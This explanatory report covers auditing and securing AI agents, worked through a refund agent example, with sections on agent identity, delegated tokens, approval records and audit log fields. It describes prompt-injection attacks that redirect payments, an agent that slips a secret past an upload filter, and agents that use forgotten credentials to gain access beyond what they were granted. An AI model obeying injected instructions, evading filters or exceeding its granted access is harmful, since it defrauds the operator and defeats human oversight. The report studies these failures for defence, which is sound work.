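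An operator can turn this advice into a rule about permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an example company where an agent that may read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If a task seems to require both, the system removes the permission to communicate. An auditor could check this rule against a list of the agent's permissions, without examining what the agent did.

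The refund agent has all three capabilities, since it reads tickets from strangers, opens customer records and sends emails. A complete ban would end the workflow. FORGE instead applies the same idea to individual actions. Its rule blocks an external message only if untrusted input influenced it and it carries sensitive data. Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE protected AgentDojo's agents about as well as information-flow control methods, which label data and restrict where it can go. The agents also completed substantially more tasks with FORGE than with those methods.

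Even FORGE's rule would probably block the shop's confirmation email, because the email follows from an untrusted ticket and uses the customer's record. The address rule makes an exception for the one outside recipient who is entitled to the data. But if an attacker persuades the agent, or anyone else at the shop, to change the address on the record, every later email will go to the attacker and still comply with the rule.

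### What the protection costs

Most evaluations report the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, the agent completed 61.3% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 54.0% without it.

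CaMeL reduced task completion somewhat more in its original evaluation. Singh and Srinivasa report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that gives the model reference numbers and short summaries in place of private data. On AgentDojo, this system reduced successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. CaMeL's separate planner may be unnecessary, since TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), completed a comparable share of tasks with an ordinary agent loop and blocked every injected instruction except in one trial.

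Such rules can add less protection to newer models. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models with no added defence resisted every attempt of one well-known attack on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A strict list of permitted payees could not improve on that, and it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The test covered only 20 pairs of task and attack per condition, and resisting one familiar attack does not guarantee resistance to others. Still, a refund agent pays new payees every day, so a fixed list would be a poor fit for the shop. An approval that names the payee gives similar protection without the list.

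How much a rule disrupts legitimate work also depends on what happens after a refusal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documents or release selected sensitive information, and suggests that a person authorise these cases. When SecureClaw blocks an action, it can suggest a safe alternative, such as saving a draft and requesting approval. Similarly, when the shop's refund service refuses a request, the agent goes to the manager instead of ending the run.

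### Where the rules stop working

Some requirements depend on judgement. A shop might want its agent to "disclose no more than necessary", but no log field records what was necessary. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural rules and leave such requirements as an open problem. The shop could replace the requirement with a list, so that a refund email may contain only the order number, the amount and the expected date, or it could require a person to review each email. The log could then show that a review took place, but not whether the reviewer judged well. FORGE also lets a rule call a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The rule then gives a definite answer, but that answer is only as reliable as the classifier.

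The address rule has this weakness because it restricts who receives an email but not what the email contains. If the agent sent the customer another customer's details, or the shop's internal notes on fraud, the run would still comply. Singh and Srinivasa studied the same problem with an agent that uploads a status report to an approved service while hidden instructions tell it to include a secret. Cutting off the agent's network access prevented all harm in their two main sets of runs, but the agent then completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in the other. When a separate program delivered requests to the approved service, both the reports and the secrets arrived again.

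The researchers then tried a filter that checked uploads for complete lines from the secret file. It let every ordinary upload through, but in two attacks the agent evaded it by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. In a small follow-up, a rule that accepted only the exact expected text blocked the attacks but also rejected harmless differences in formatting. After the researchers adjusted the rule to ignore formatting, it accepted the harmless versions and still blocked the attacks. The study used one model and very few tasks, so its counts are weak evidence of how often such failures occur. For the shop, the result supports using a fixed email template with a few blanks rather than searching for forbidden content.

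Rules about types of action have a similar limit, because an attack can use the same type of action as the user's legitimate task. This happened in 78% of the remaining problem cases in the AgentDojo tests in *Bounded Agents* (2026). The standard for an agent that sends money therefore has to refer to amounts, payees and approvals.

The standard can also fail to cover an action. Suppose the shop later gives its agent a tool for issuing gift vouchers, and the agent sends an unhappy customer a voucher for 340 euros. None of the three rules mentions vouchers, so the run complies with all of them. The shop can guard against this by adding a rule that any action not on a list of permitted actions is a violation. This rule is easy to decide because it requires only the name of each tool. But it will also stop the agent from doing useful things that nobody anticipated, and someone at the shop will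 have to review those refusals and extend the list.

### Giving the standard to the agents

Agents can also read a standard before they start work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written safety specification changes how teams of agents behave. In one task, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents to build a hospital program that would decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The team was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. The researchers then measured what share of cases the finished program caught.

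Teams generally produced less safe programs than a single agent using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases. The researchers then tried several remedies. Their estimates, which combine the results from all five models, compare each remedy with an ordinary team:

| Change to the team | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
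|---|---|
| Manager agent writes a safety specification and shares it with all coders | 15 points |
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any file | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |

The specification helped modestly on average, but its effect varied between models. Only the combination reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The combination also worked best in a second task, building a news recommender, though one model's teams remained 8 points below a single agent.

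Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the complete program, notice harm and try to fix it. These behaviours accounted for about three quarters of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. They infer that the specification made each agent more cautious within its own part of the work without prompting anyone to check the whole.

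The study covered only Claude models, and its agents built software and wrote consulting proposals instead of handling payments. The specification was also written for agents to read, not for a program to check. If the shop adds an agent that clears approval requests, the results suggest giving both agents the standard and making one responsible for the whole refund, because each may otherwise attend only to its own part.

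## Tying each action to an agent and to the person who authorised it

A log can show that a refund complied with the approval rule without showing which agent issued it or who authorised that agent. The refund service can record only the identity sent with each request, so whether the log includes these two facts depends mainly on how the agent logs in.

Suppose that a support employee, Ana, assigns ticket 5127 to the agent. The run then goes as before, and a manager approves the refund.

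### What the log shows under each kind of login

| How the agent logs in | Refund service's log entry for step 5 | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Account 42 paid 340 euros | Which program paid, and for whom? |
| Ana's own login | Ana paid 340 euros | Did Ana pay, or did an agent? |
| The agent's own identity | The support agent paid 340 euros | Who gave the agent this job? |
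| The agent's own identity, with access delegated by Ana | The support agent paid 340 euros on behalf of Ana | Did Ana want this payment? |

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent that a team launches in a hurry under an existing service account. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details. They have chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, but none of these gives a clear account on its own. The incident is invented, but shared accounts were common in the Aembit survey.

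If an agent uses Ana's login, the log entry for a refund is the same whether she or the agent issued it. Ana could plausibly deny refunds she issued, and she would be unable to prove that the agent issued the others. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes how people give agents their passwords, or run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. Both practices undermine non-repudiation, the property that nobody can credibly deny an action they took.

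The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Without that link, the log identifies the agent but not Ana, who authorised the action.

If the ticket system starts the agent automatically at night, no one authorises that particular run, so the shop can only record the employee who answers for the agent, whom Bradshaw calls a sponsor. The log should record sponsors separately from people who authorise runs, since a sponsor may never have heard of the ticket the agent is handling.

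An identity is also only as reliable as the credential behind it. Many agents use an API key, which works like a password for software and may stay valid for years. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that anyone who obtains a key can use it, and that keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. A log entry for a call made with a key therefore shows that the caller had the key, but not who the caller was.

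### Delegated access step by step

Delegated access lets Ana pass on part of her authority without sharing her password. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0. Booth and colleagues note that it is also the main way of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol. An OAuth authorisation server issues tokens, which are short statements of who may do what and until when. It signs each token so that other systems can check it.

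For the refund, the process could go like this:

1. Ana signs in as usual and assigns the ticket. The harness receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent's software presents its own credential.
3. The harness sends both to the authorisation server and requests a token for the refund service.
4. The server checks whether this agent may act for Ana. It then issues a token that names both of them, permits only refunds and expires after a few minutes.
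5. The harness attaches the token to the refund request. The refund service checks it and logs both names with the payment.

For step 2, the shop could use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for identifying running software, known as workloads. The support agent's name might be `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent`. A companion program, SPIRE, checks facts about the software, such as which machine it is on, then gives it a short-lived credential for that name, so the shop has no permanent password that someone could copy.

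A SPIFFE name may cover many runs, so the shop should log a run identifier beside the agent's name. If ten copies of the support agent are working at once, for example, all ten may have the same name. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a related discussion at IETF 127, a meeting of the body that writes many internet standards. Flanagan writes that specialists have not always clearly distinguished the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running instance of it.

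Steps 3 and 4 use OAuth token exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The request contains a "subject token" for the person and can include an "actor token" for whoever is acting on that person's behalf. In the new token, the `sub` field names Ana and the `act` field names the agent.

RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Ana. The refund service then cannot distinguish the agent's requests from hers, so its log attributes both to her, as it would if the agent had used her login. Even when a company uses token exchange, an auditor should check that the `act` field is present and that the target system logs it.

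The refund service should log the token's contents and identifier instead of the token itself, because anyone who copied an unexpired token from the log might be able to use it. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend a protection called DPoP, which requires the sender to prove that it also holds a secret key. Without such protection, a thief's payments could appear in the log under the agent's name.

### When one agent delegates to another

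Suppose the shop moves payments to a second agent. The support agent still reads tickets and writes to customers, but a payments agent now makes the refund requests. Before each request, the payments agent exchanges the token it received from the support agent for a new one, which might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "jti": "token-881",
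  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/payments-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/support-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Here `iss` is the authorisation server, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, `jti` is the token's identifier and `scope` is the permission. The times of issue (`iat`) and expiry (`exp`) are in seconds, five minutes apart. The outer `act` field names the agent acting now, and the inner one names the agent that delegated to it. The chain runs from the payments agent through the support agent to Ana.

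Under RFC 8693, the refund service must ignore the inner `act` field, which names the support agent, when it decides whether to allow a request. The service therefore can't use that name to block a bad refund, but an auditor needs it to see which agent gave the payments agent the task.

The authorisation server signs the token as a whole, so an auditor has to trust the server's record of who delegated to whom. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance instead describes a signed record for each delegation, showing who authorised whom, when and with what permissions. The receiving system could then verify the chain without consulting a central registry.

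In the alliance's scheme, permissions can only narrow from one agent to the next. RFC 8693 leaves this to the authorisation server, so the shop would have to configure its server to refuse any request to expand them. Fisher and Galluzzo mention a specification called Transaction Tokens, whose developers are looking at ways to carry such limits along a chain of calls.

A single `sub` field also works poorly when a run involves several people. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for more than one party in one task. At the shop, Ana assigned the ticket and the manager authorised the amount. The token names only Ana, so evidence of the manager's decision has to come from the approval record.

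Recording the full chain can also expose personal information. Flanagan warns that shared identifiers could let different services link one person's activities, and adds that a service can verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. If an outside supplier ran the refund service, the shop could replace Ana's name in the token with a code that only the shop can translate, and the shop's auditors could still follow the chain back to her.

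### Measuring gaps in the chain

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a log records responsibility. For each action, the true responsibility chain runs from the executor back to the person or system that started it. They count how many links they can recover from the log, beginning with the executor and stopping at the first gap.

attribution completeness = (actions whose full chain is recoverable) ÷ (all policy-relevant actions)

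attribution chain depth = (total number of links recovered) ÷ (all policy-relevant actions)

Suppose all six steps of the refund run are policy-relevant and only people and agents count as links. The manager takes an hour to approve the refund. By then the five-minute token has expired, so the payments agent obtains a new one in its own name that doesn't identify Ana or the support agent.

| Step | True chain | Links | Links recovered |
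|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read ticket | support agent, Ana | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Open customer record | support agent, Ana | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Refund refused | payments agent, support agent, Ana | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Request approval | support agent, Ana | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Refund paid | payments agent, support agent, Ana | 3 | 1 |
| 6. Send email | support agent, Ana | 2 | 2 |

The log contains the full chain for five of the six actions, so attribution completeness is 5/6, or about 0.83. Attribution chain depth is (2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 2)/6 = 2. If no link were broken, completeness would be 1 and depth would be 14/6, or about 2.33.

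The one incomplete chain belongs to the only action that moved money, but completeness is still 0.83 because the measure gives reading a ticket and paying a refund the same weight. The shop should therefore also report completeness separately for payments. Depth is harder to interpret because it depends on how many agents the shop uses. If one agent did everything, a perfect log would also have a depth of 2. Nian and colleagues treat depth as a diagnostic figure and include only completeness in their test of whether a run is auditable.

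Both measures require knowing the true chains. The shop knows them in a test run it set up, but in a disputed live run the true chain may be what the auditor is trying to find.

Complete chains are also hard to collect. Nian and colleagues use Aegis, a tool that checks calls before they run, as evidence. It records the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain behind them. They list capturing whole chains across different agent frameworks as an open problem. If several agents' outputs jointly lead to an action, there is no single chain to recover, so they propose mapping the network of influences instead.

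### Approvals as evidence

The manager's decision is the clearest evidence that a person authorised the 340 euros. But an entry that says only "request approved" doesn't show what the manager agreed to. To be useful as evidence, the approval record should contain:

- the exact action, amount, payee and ticket that the manager saw
- the manager's identity, taken from the manager's own sign-in
- the time of the decision and the time when the approval expires
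- the payment that used the approval, so that no other payment can use it

A program can link the approval to the payment with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The approval system shows the manager the refund's details and stores a hash of them with the decision. Before paying, the refund service computes the hash of the request it received and refuses to pay if the two hashes differ. This stops an agent from using an approval for one payee to pay another. European rules for online payments similarly make the code that confirms a payment valid only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.

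Ordinary code should fill in the approval screen from the request itself. If the model writes the description, an attacker's hidden instructions could make it describe a refund to the customer when the request is for a payment to the attacker's account. The manager would then not have authorised the payment that was made.

An approval without an expiry date could let the agent pay on Friday what the manager approved on Monday, even if the customer has received a replacement machine in between. To cover expiry and the choice of approver, the shop can add two conditions to its approval rule, where p is the payment and a is the approval:

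```
approver(a) is on the list of authorised managers
time(p) < expiry(a)
```

The log now also needs the approver, the expiry time and the time of payment.

The approver's name is good evidence only if agents cannot use the manager's login. If the manager runs a personal assistant agent under their own account, that agent might be able to open the approval system and approve the refund. The log would then wrongly show that the manager made the decision.

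The shop can also put the approved details into the token. Fisher and Galluzzo mention Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for detailed permissions. With it, the payments agent could receive a token for one refund of 340 euros to payee P on ticket 5127, rather than permission to issue refunds in general.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve more actions can make each approval less meaningful. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to attacks in which criminals keep sending someone login prompts until the person accepts one to make the prompts stop. An agent that constantly asks for permission similarly trains people to click "allow" without thinking. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that this undermines the accountability approvals should provide.

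Suppose the manager receives 300 refund requests in a day and approves each within two seconds. The approval rule returns "comply" for every payment, yet few auditors would accept that the manager had considered them. A logged click is evidence that someone using the manager's login accepted the displayed details at a certain time, but not that the person read or understood them.

The shop can make the record more informative by logging when the details appeared, when the manager responded and how many requests the manager refused. These figures need careful interpretation, and they are more useful for questioning a claim of oversight than for proving one. A quick approval may be reasonable for a familiar case, and a slow one may mean that the manager was away.

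Fewer approval requests would help more. The shop could raise the 200-euro limit, but then more refunds would go unchecked. Alternatively, a person could approve a plan for the whole run. Fisher and Galluzzo report that some model providers are working on such "flight plans" to reduce the number of prompts. A plan works as evidence only if it is specific. "Refund ticket 5127, up to 340 euros, to payee P" leaves the agent little room, while "resolve the customer's complaint" could cover almost anything.

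The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent could use it to ask for passwords and then act as that person. The protocol's specification also warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

### NIST's project on agent identity

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, proposed a project on these problems in February 2026. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to bind agents' actions to human authorisation and how agents can log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". They also asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link its identity to that of a human approver. Comments closed on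 2 April.

The project would cover agents inside companies, where the operator controls both the agents and the systems they use. Its suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development. The first phase excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover, for example, a customer's shopping agent that contacts a shop to request a refund.

The August post draws on public comments on the concept paper. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that companies should build on existing identity standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, though they acknowledge that these will have to evolve. They attribute many current problems to abandoning established practice for speed. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, was more cautious in a submission to NIST. It described the infrastructure as "still maturing in its use and deployment" and saw a gap between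 what users and agents expect of it and what companies have put in place.

On 27 October, the centre published the second post in its series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. The August post had announced it as a guide to the identity and authorisation principles needed for durable agent design. In September, NIST (2026) had also finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

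The project's main product, a practice guide, is still only planned. According to the concept paper, it will be based on example systems built from commercial products in the centre's laboratory. The August post also announced an online resource hub and further publications. NIST's website lists the Booth and colleagues paper itself as a draft.

### A valid token does not show intent

The concept paper's question about logging intent is hard to answer. A valid token shows that the authorisation server allowed this agent to issue refunds on Ana's behalf for five minutes, but not that Ana wanted a particular refund. The harness could log the model's explanation for the refund, but that explanation may be inaccurate.

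Suppose an attacker submits a ticket with hidden instructions to pay 190 euros to account Q, and Ana assigns the ticket to the support agent without noticing them. The agent follows the instructions and passes the job to the payments agent, which obtains a valid token. The refund service finds a valid signature, the right permission and an unexpired token, and pays. The log contains a complete chain from the payments agent to Ana, so attribution completeness is 1, although Ana never intended the payment.

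Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. Better authentication would not help, because every party in the chain is who it appears to be. Flanagan similarly writes of access in general that the identity of the software making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

An auditor should therefore read "on behalf of Ana" to mean only that the agent acted under Ana's authority. A separate investigation is needed to establish whether Ana made a mistake or where the instruction came from. If the shop treats the name in the token as proof of fault, it may blame an employee for a payment that an attacker caused.

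The fraudulent refund also complies with all three of the shop's rules. It names an open ticket, and the agent could still send the confirmation to the address on the customer record. At 190 euros it needs no approval, so the rules don't require anyone to check the payee. The shop can close this gap by requiring every refund to go to the payment account on the customer record unless a manager approves a different account.

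Identity controls can still limit what a misled agent does. If the authorisation server took the payee from the customer record and wrote it into the token, the refund service could refuse a payment to account Q. But Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with tightly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. If the agent found and used an old key for account 42, the log would record the payment under that account, without identifying the support agent or Ana.

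## What an agent's audit log must record

An auditor needs amounts, payees, recipients and ticket status to check the refund rules. Tracing responsibility requires the names of the agent and the person who authorised it. The log must also record what the agent tried and failed to do, and which software version was running. The shop has to build these fields into its log before the first run.

### The fields of an entry

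Each entry describes one action by the agent, together with any response from a system or a person.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | When did this happen, and what came before it? |
| Run and parent step | Which run does the action belong to, and which earlier step led to it? |
| Agent | Which agent acted, and which running copy of it? |
| Model and configuration version | Which model, instructions, tools and rules were in use? |
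| Authorising person | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Tool | Which system did the agent call, and for which operation? |
| Arguments | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Result | What did the system return? |
| Data class | How sensitive was the data, and who may read it? |
| Rule and verdict | Which rule did the software check, and what did it decide? |
| Approval | Who approved the action, and for what amount and payee? |
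| Outcome | Did the action take effect, fail or end in doubt? |

Timestamps alone may not show the order of events, because two entries can share a millisecond and the clocks on two machines can differ by more than the time between an approval and a payment. The harness should therefore also number the entries in each run.

The log needs separate fields for the result and the outcome because the refund service may pay without confirming the payment, which leaves the result empty and the outcome unknown. If the harness records "failed" instead and a second payment follows, an auditor may conclude that the second payment was the only one.

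A model's name can cover several versions. OpenTelemetry's format has one field for the model that the software requested, such as `gpt-4`, and another for the model that answered, such as `gpt-4-0613`.

The recorded verdict is the checking software's decision during the run, and that decision may have been wrong. An auditor should work out the verdict again from the other fields. If the two verdicts differ, either the checking software or the log has a fault.

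### The refund run, entry by entry

Suppose again that Ana assigns ticket 5127 and a single support agent handles all of it. The harness records the following entries, where C is the customer, A the customer's email address, P the customer's payment account and M the manager:

| No. | Start and end | Request | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:02–10:00:03 | Read ticket 5127 | Complaint text, status open | Read |
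| 2 | 10:00:05–10:00:06 | Open the record of customer C | Address A, account P | Read |
| 3 | 10:00:11–10:00:12 | Refund 340 euros to P, ticket 5127 | Over 200 euros without approval, status open | Refused |
| 4 | 10:00:20–11:01:50 | Approve 340 euros to P, ticket 5127 | M approves 340 euros to P, approval 77 | Approved |
| 5 | 11:01:58–11:01:59 | Refund 340 euros to P, ticket 5127, approval 77 | Payment 903, status open | Paid |
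| 6 | 11:02:07–11:02:08 | Email A about the refund | Mail server accepts the message | Sent |

With every field included, entry 5 might look like this:

```
{
  "run": "run-2041",
  "entry": 5,
  "parent": 4,
  "retry_of": 3,
  "started": "2026-12-05T11:01:58Z",
  "finished": "2026-12-05T11:01:59Z",
  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/support-agent",
  "agent_copy": "copy-3",
  "model": "model-a-2026-11",
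  "configuration": "refunds-12",
  "authorised_by": "ana",
  "tool": "refunds.create",
  "arguments": {"amount_eur": 340, "payee": "P", "ticket": 5127},
  "data_class": "customer and support team",
  "rules": {"approval": "comply", "ticket": "comply"},
  "approval": {"id": 77, "approver": "M", "approved_amount_eur": 340,
               "approved_payee": "P", "expires": "2026-12-05T17:00:00Z"},
  "result": {"payment": 903, "ticket_status": "open"},
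  "outcome": "paid"
}
```

The harness should log the request before it sends the call, then add the result when it arrives. If the harness crashes in between, the log will still contain the request without a result, so an auditor will know to look for the payment in the refund service's books. If the harness logged only after a reply, the log would have no record of the payment.

### Refusals, retries, fallbacks and handovers

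Suppose the agent had asked for 250 euros after the refusal in entry 3, been refused again, then asked for 200 and succeeded. An auditor could tell that the agent found the limit by trial and error only if the log recorded both refusals.

A harness can easily record a refused tool call as a success. Under the Model Context Protocol, the refusal arrives as a normal result with the field `isError` set to true, while protocol errors cover faults such as an unknown tool. Software that logs only protocol errors as failures would list a refused 340-euro transaction as completed. The harness must read the outcome from inside the result and record it in the log.

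Each retry should also record which attempt it repeats, as `retry_of` does above. Without that link, an auditor who finds two requests for 340 euros has to guess whether the agent was retrying one refund or handling two separate ones.

A fallback is a substitute that takes over when the first choice fails. The harness might switch to a backup model during an outage, or the agent might offer a voucher because the refund service is down. The log entry should name what failed and what replaced it. If the backup model follows the shop's instructions less reliably, the shop can discover this only by comparing runs with and without it.

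When one agent hands a task to another, the log should record the task as the first agent passed it on. If a shop's support agent asks the payments agent to refund customer P, and the money goes to Q, the handover entry shows which agent changed the payee.

### Measuring what a log leaves out

Nian and colleagues define four measures of how completely a log describes a run. Two concern single actions:

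action coverage = (policy-relevant actions with at least one recorded field) ÷ (all policy-relevant actions)

record fidelity = the average, over the covered actions, of (needed fields in the log) ÷ (needed fields)

The needed fields are the smallest set from which an auditor could reconstruct the action's effect on the outside world.

The other two measures concern phases, which are unbroken stretches of steps with the same purpose, such as an approval or a retry. A phase counts as observed if an auditor can tell from the log that it happened and what kind it was.

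lifecycle phase coverage = (observed phases) ÷ (all phases)

gap burden = the total length of the unobserved phases, in steps or in time

Suppose a shallow log of the refund run keeps only the time and tool name of each completed call. It omits step 3 because the service refused the call, and step 4 because a separate part of the harness handles approvals. The full log contains the six entries above, with the text of the ticket and the email.

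| Step | Phase | Needed fields | In shallow log | In full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read ticket | Gathering information | time, tool, ticket | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2. Open record | Gathering information | time, tool, customer, address | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 3. Refund refused | First attempt | time, tool, amount, payee, ticket, reason for refusal | none | 6 of 6 |
| 4. Approval | Approval | time, tool, approved amount, approved payee, manager, decision | none | 6 of 6 |
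| 5. Refund paid | Retry | time, tool, amount, payee, ticket, approval used | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 6. Send email | Notification | time, tool, recipient, text | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The shallow log covers four of the six actions. Two of the five phases, information gathering and notification, are recognisable from it. The log includes step 5 but doesn't identify it as a retry, so the retry phase counts as unobserved.

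| Measure | Shallow log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 4/6, or about 0.67 | 1 |
| Record fidelity | (2/3 + 2/4 + 2/6 + 2/4)/4 = 0.50 | 1 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1 |
| Gap burden | 3 steps | 0 steps |

Gap burden depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. The shallow log is missing half of the run's steps but 3,692 of its 3,726 seconds, because the agent spent most of the run waiting for the manager. Nian and colleagues require an operator to choose one unit and keep to it.

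Record fidelity can fall when a log improves by covering more steps. If the shop extended the shallow log to all six steps but still recorded only times and tool names, coverage would rise to 1. Fidelity would drop from 0.50 to 0.44, because the two new entries would each hold only two of six needed fields. An operator who reports fidelity should therefore report coverage too.

Even a fidelity of 1 doesn't guarantee that a program can check every rule. The needed fields for a refund leave out the ticket's status, because the payment has the same effect whether the ticket is open or closed, but the ticket rule depends on that status. The paper gives no guidance on what scores are good enough. As with attribution completeness, the shop can reliably compute the scores only for test runs.

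### When an entry is missing

If the log of a 340-euro refund contains no approval, either nobody approved the refund or the harness failed to record the approval. Lifecycle phase coverage can't distinguish these cases in a live run. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem unsolved.

The harness can remove some of the ambiguity by recording decisions not to act. For a refund of 150 euros, it can write "approval not required, amount within limit", so that a missing approval entry no longer has to be read as a normal case. A gap in the sequence numbers can reveal a lost entry. But if part of the program never calls the logging code, there is no gap, because no number was assigned.

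Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, had a gap in its audit logging in 2025. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that under some conditions Copilot could summarise a file for a user without the log recording that anyone had accessed it. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, published that August, Korman wrote that Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it within weeks of the report. He said Microsoft did not plan to notify customers, and that it assigned no public vulnerability number because the fix reached them automatically.

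The fix could not add the missing entries to older logs. If a company had searched its log to find out whether a departing employee had used Copilot to read a confidential file, an empty result would have looked like evidence that the employee had not. Without a notice from Microsoft, the company would have had no reason to doubt that result.

### Three formats compared

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover model calls, agent operations and MCP traffic. Each operation becomes a "span", a record with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it, so the format handles timing and parent steps well. For a model call, the conventions always require only the operation type and the provider name. They recommend against recording the list of available tools by default because it can be long.

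The format is also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. A company that adopts them now should log which version it used.

TinyFish, a software vendor, argues in its newsletter that OpenTelemetry designed the format for developers. The fields for an agent's identifier, name and version show which software ran, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised it, under what constraints, and whether it stayed within them. The shop could add its own fields for Ana, the manager's approval and the rule verdicts, but another company's audit software would not recognise them.

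*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for auditing. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI submitted it to the IETF in March 2026 and revised it in August. It is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it. The March version requires eleven fields in every record, including the agent and its version, the session, the type of action and a hash that links the record to the one before. The outcome must be "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" or "escalated", so the refusal in entry 3 has an obvious place.

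The refund's amount and payee do not fit the draft's defined fields. To protect privacy, a tool-call record holds a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments. An auditor who has a copy of the request from elsewhere can confirm that it matches, but cannot read 340 euros from the record. The manager's approval also fits badly. Sharif defines record types for an agent's own decisions and for escalation to a person, and an optional field for human overrides, but no field for an approved amount, an approved payee or the person who authorised the run. If the shop used only the defined fields, an auditor could not check the approval rule or the address rule. The shop would have to add its own fields to a record's details, which the draft allows.

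*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record of how a company chose, adapted, tested and deployed a model. In one hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank's investigators need to know which version was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, who approved the release, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many companies.

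The framework records approvals, waivers and sign-offs as separate events, each with its reasons and scope. It also versions prompts, tool descriptions and safety policies, so that every change has an author and a date. Nian and colleagues object that its events cover a model's lifecycle but leave out tool calls, retries and handovers during a run. The shop needs both kinds of record. Entry 5 names configuration "refunds-12", which helps an auditor only if another record shows what that version contained and who approved it.

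| Question about the refund | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the agent request, and for whom? | Optional field for the arguments | Hash of the arguments | Not covered |
| Did a refusal come first? | Error type, if the software treats the refusal as an error | Outcome "denied" | Not covered |
| Who authorised the agent's run? | No field | No field | Not covered |
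| Which setup was in use, and who approved it? | Model and agent version, no approver | Agent version and optional model name, no approver | Versions, changes and approvals |

### Whether the Model Context Protocol lacks a logging standard

In September 2026, the privacy association IAPP published *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* by the software engineer Kapil Duraphe. Duraphe credits MCP's July release with giving companies central control over which agents may reach which systems, but criticizes the protocol for having no built-in standards for tracing and logging.

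The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends logging tool usage but does not specify any fields or format. Its deprecated feature for log messages would also have made a poor audit log, because a server may send messages about a request only if the client asked for them in that request, and the messages must not contain personal information. The refund service therefore could not have used them to report the payee.

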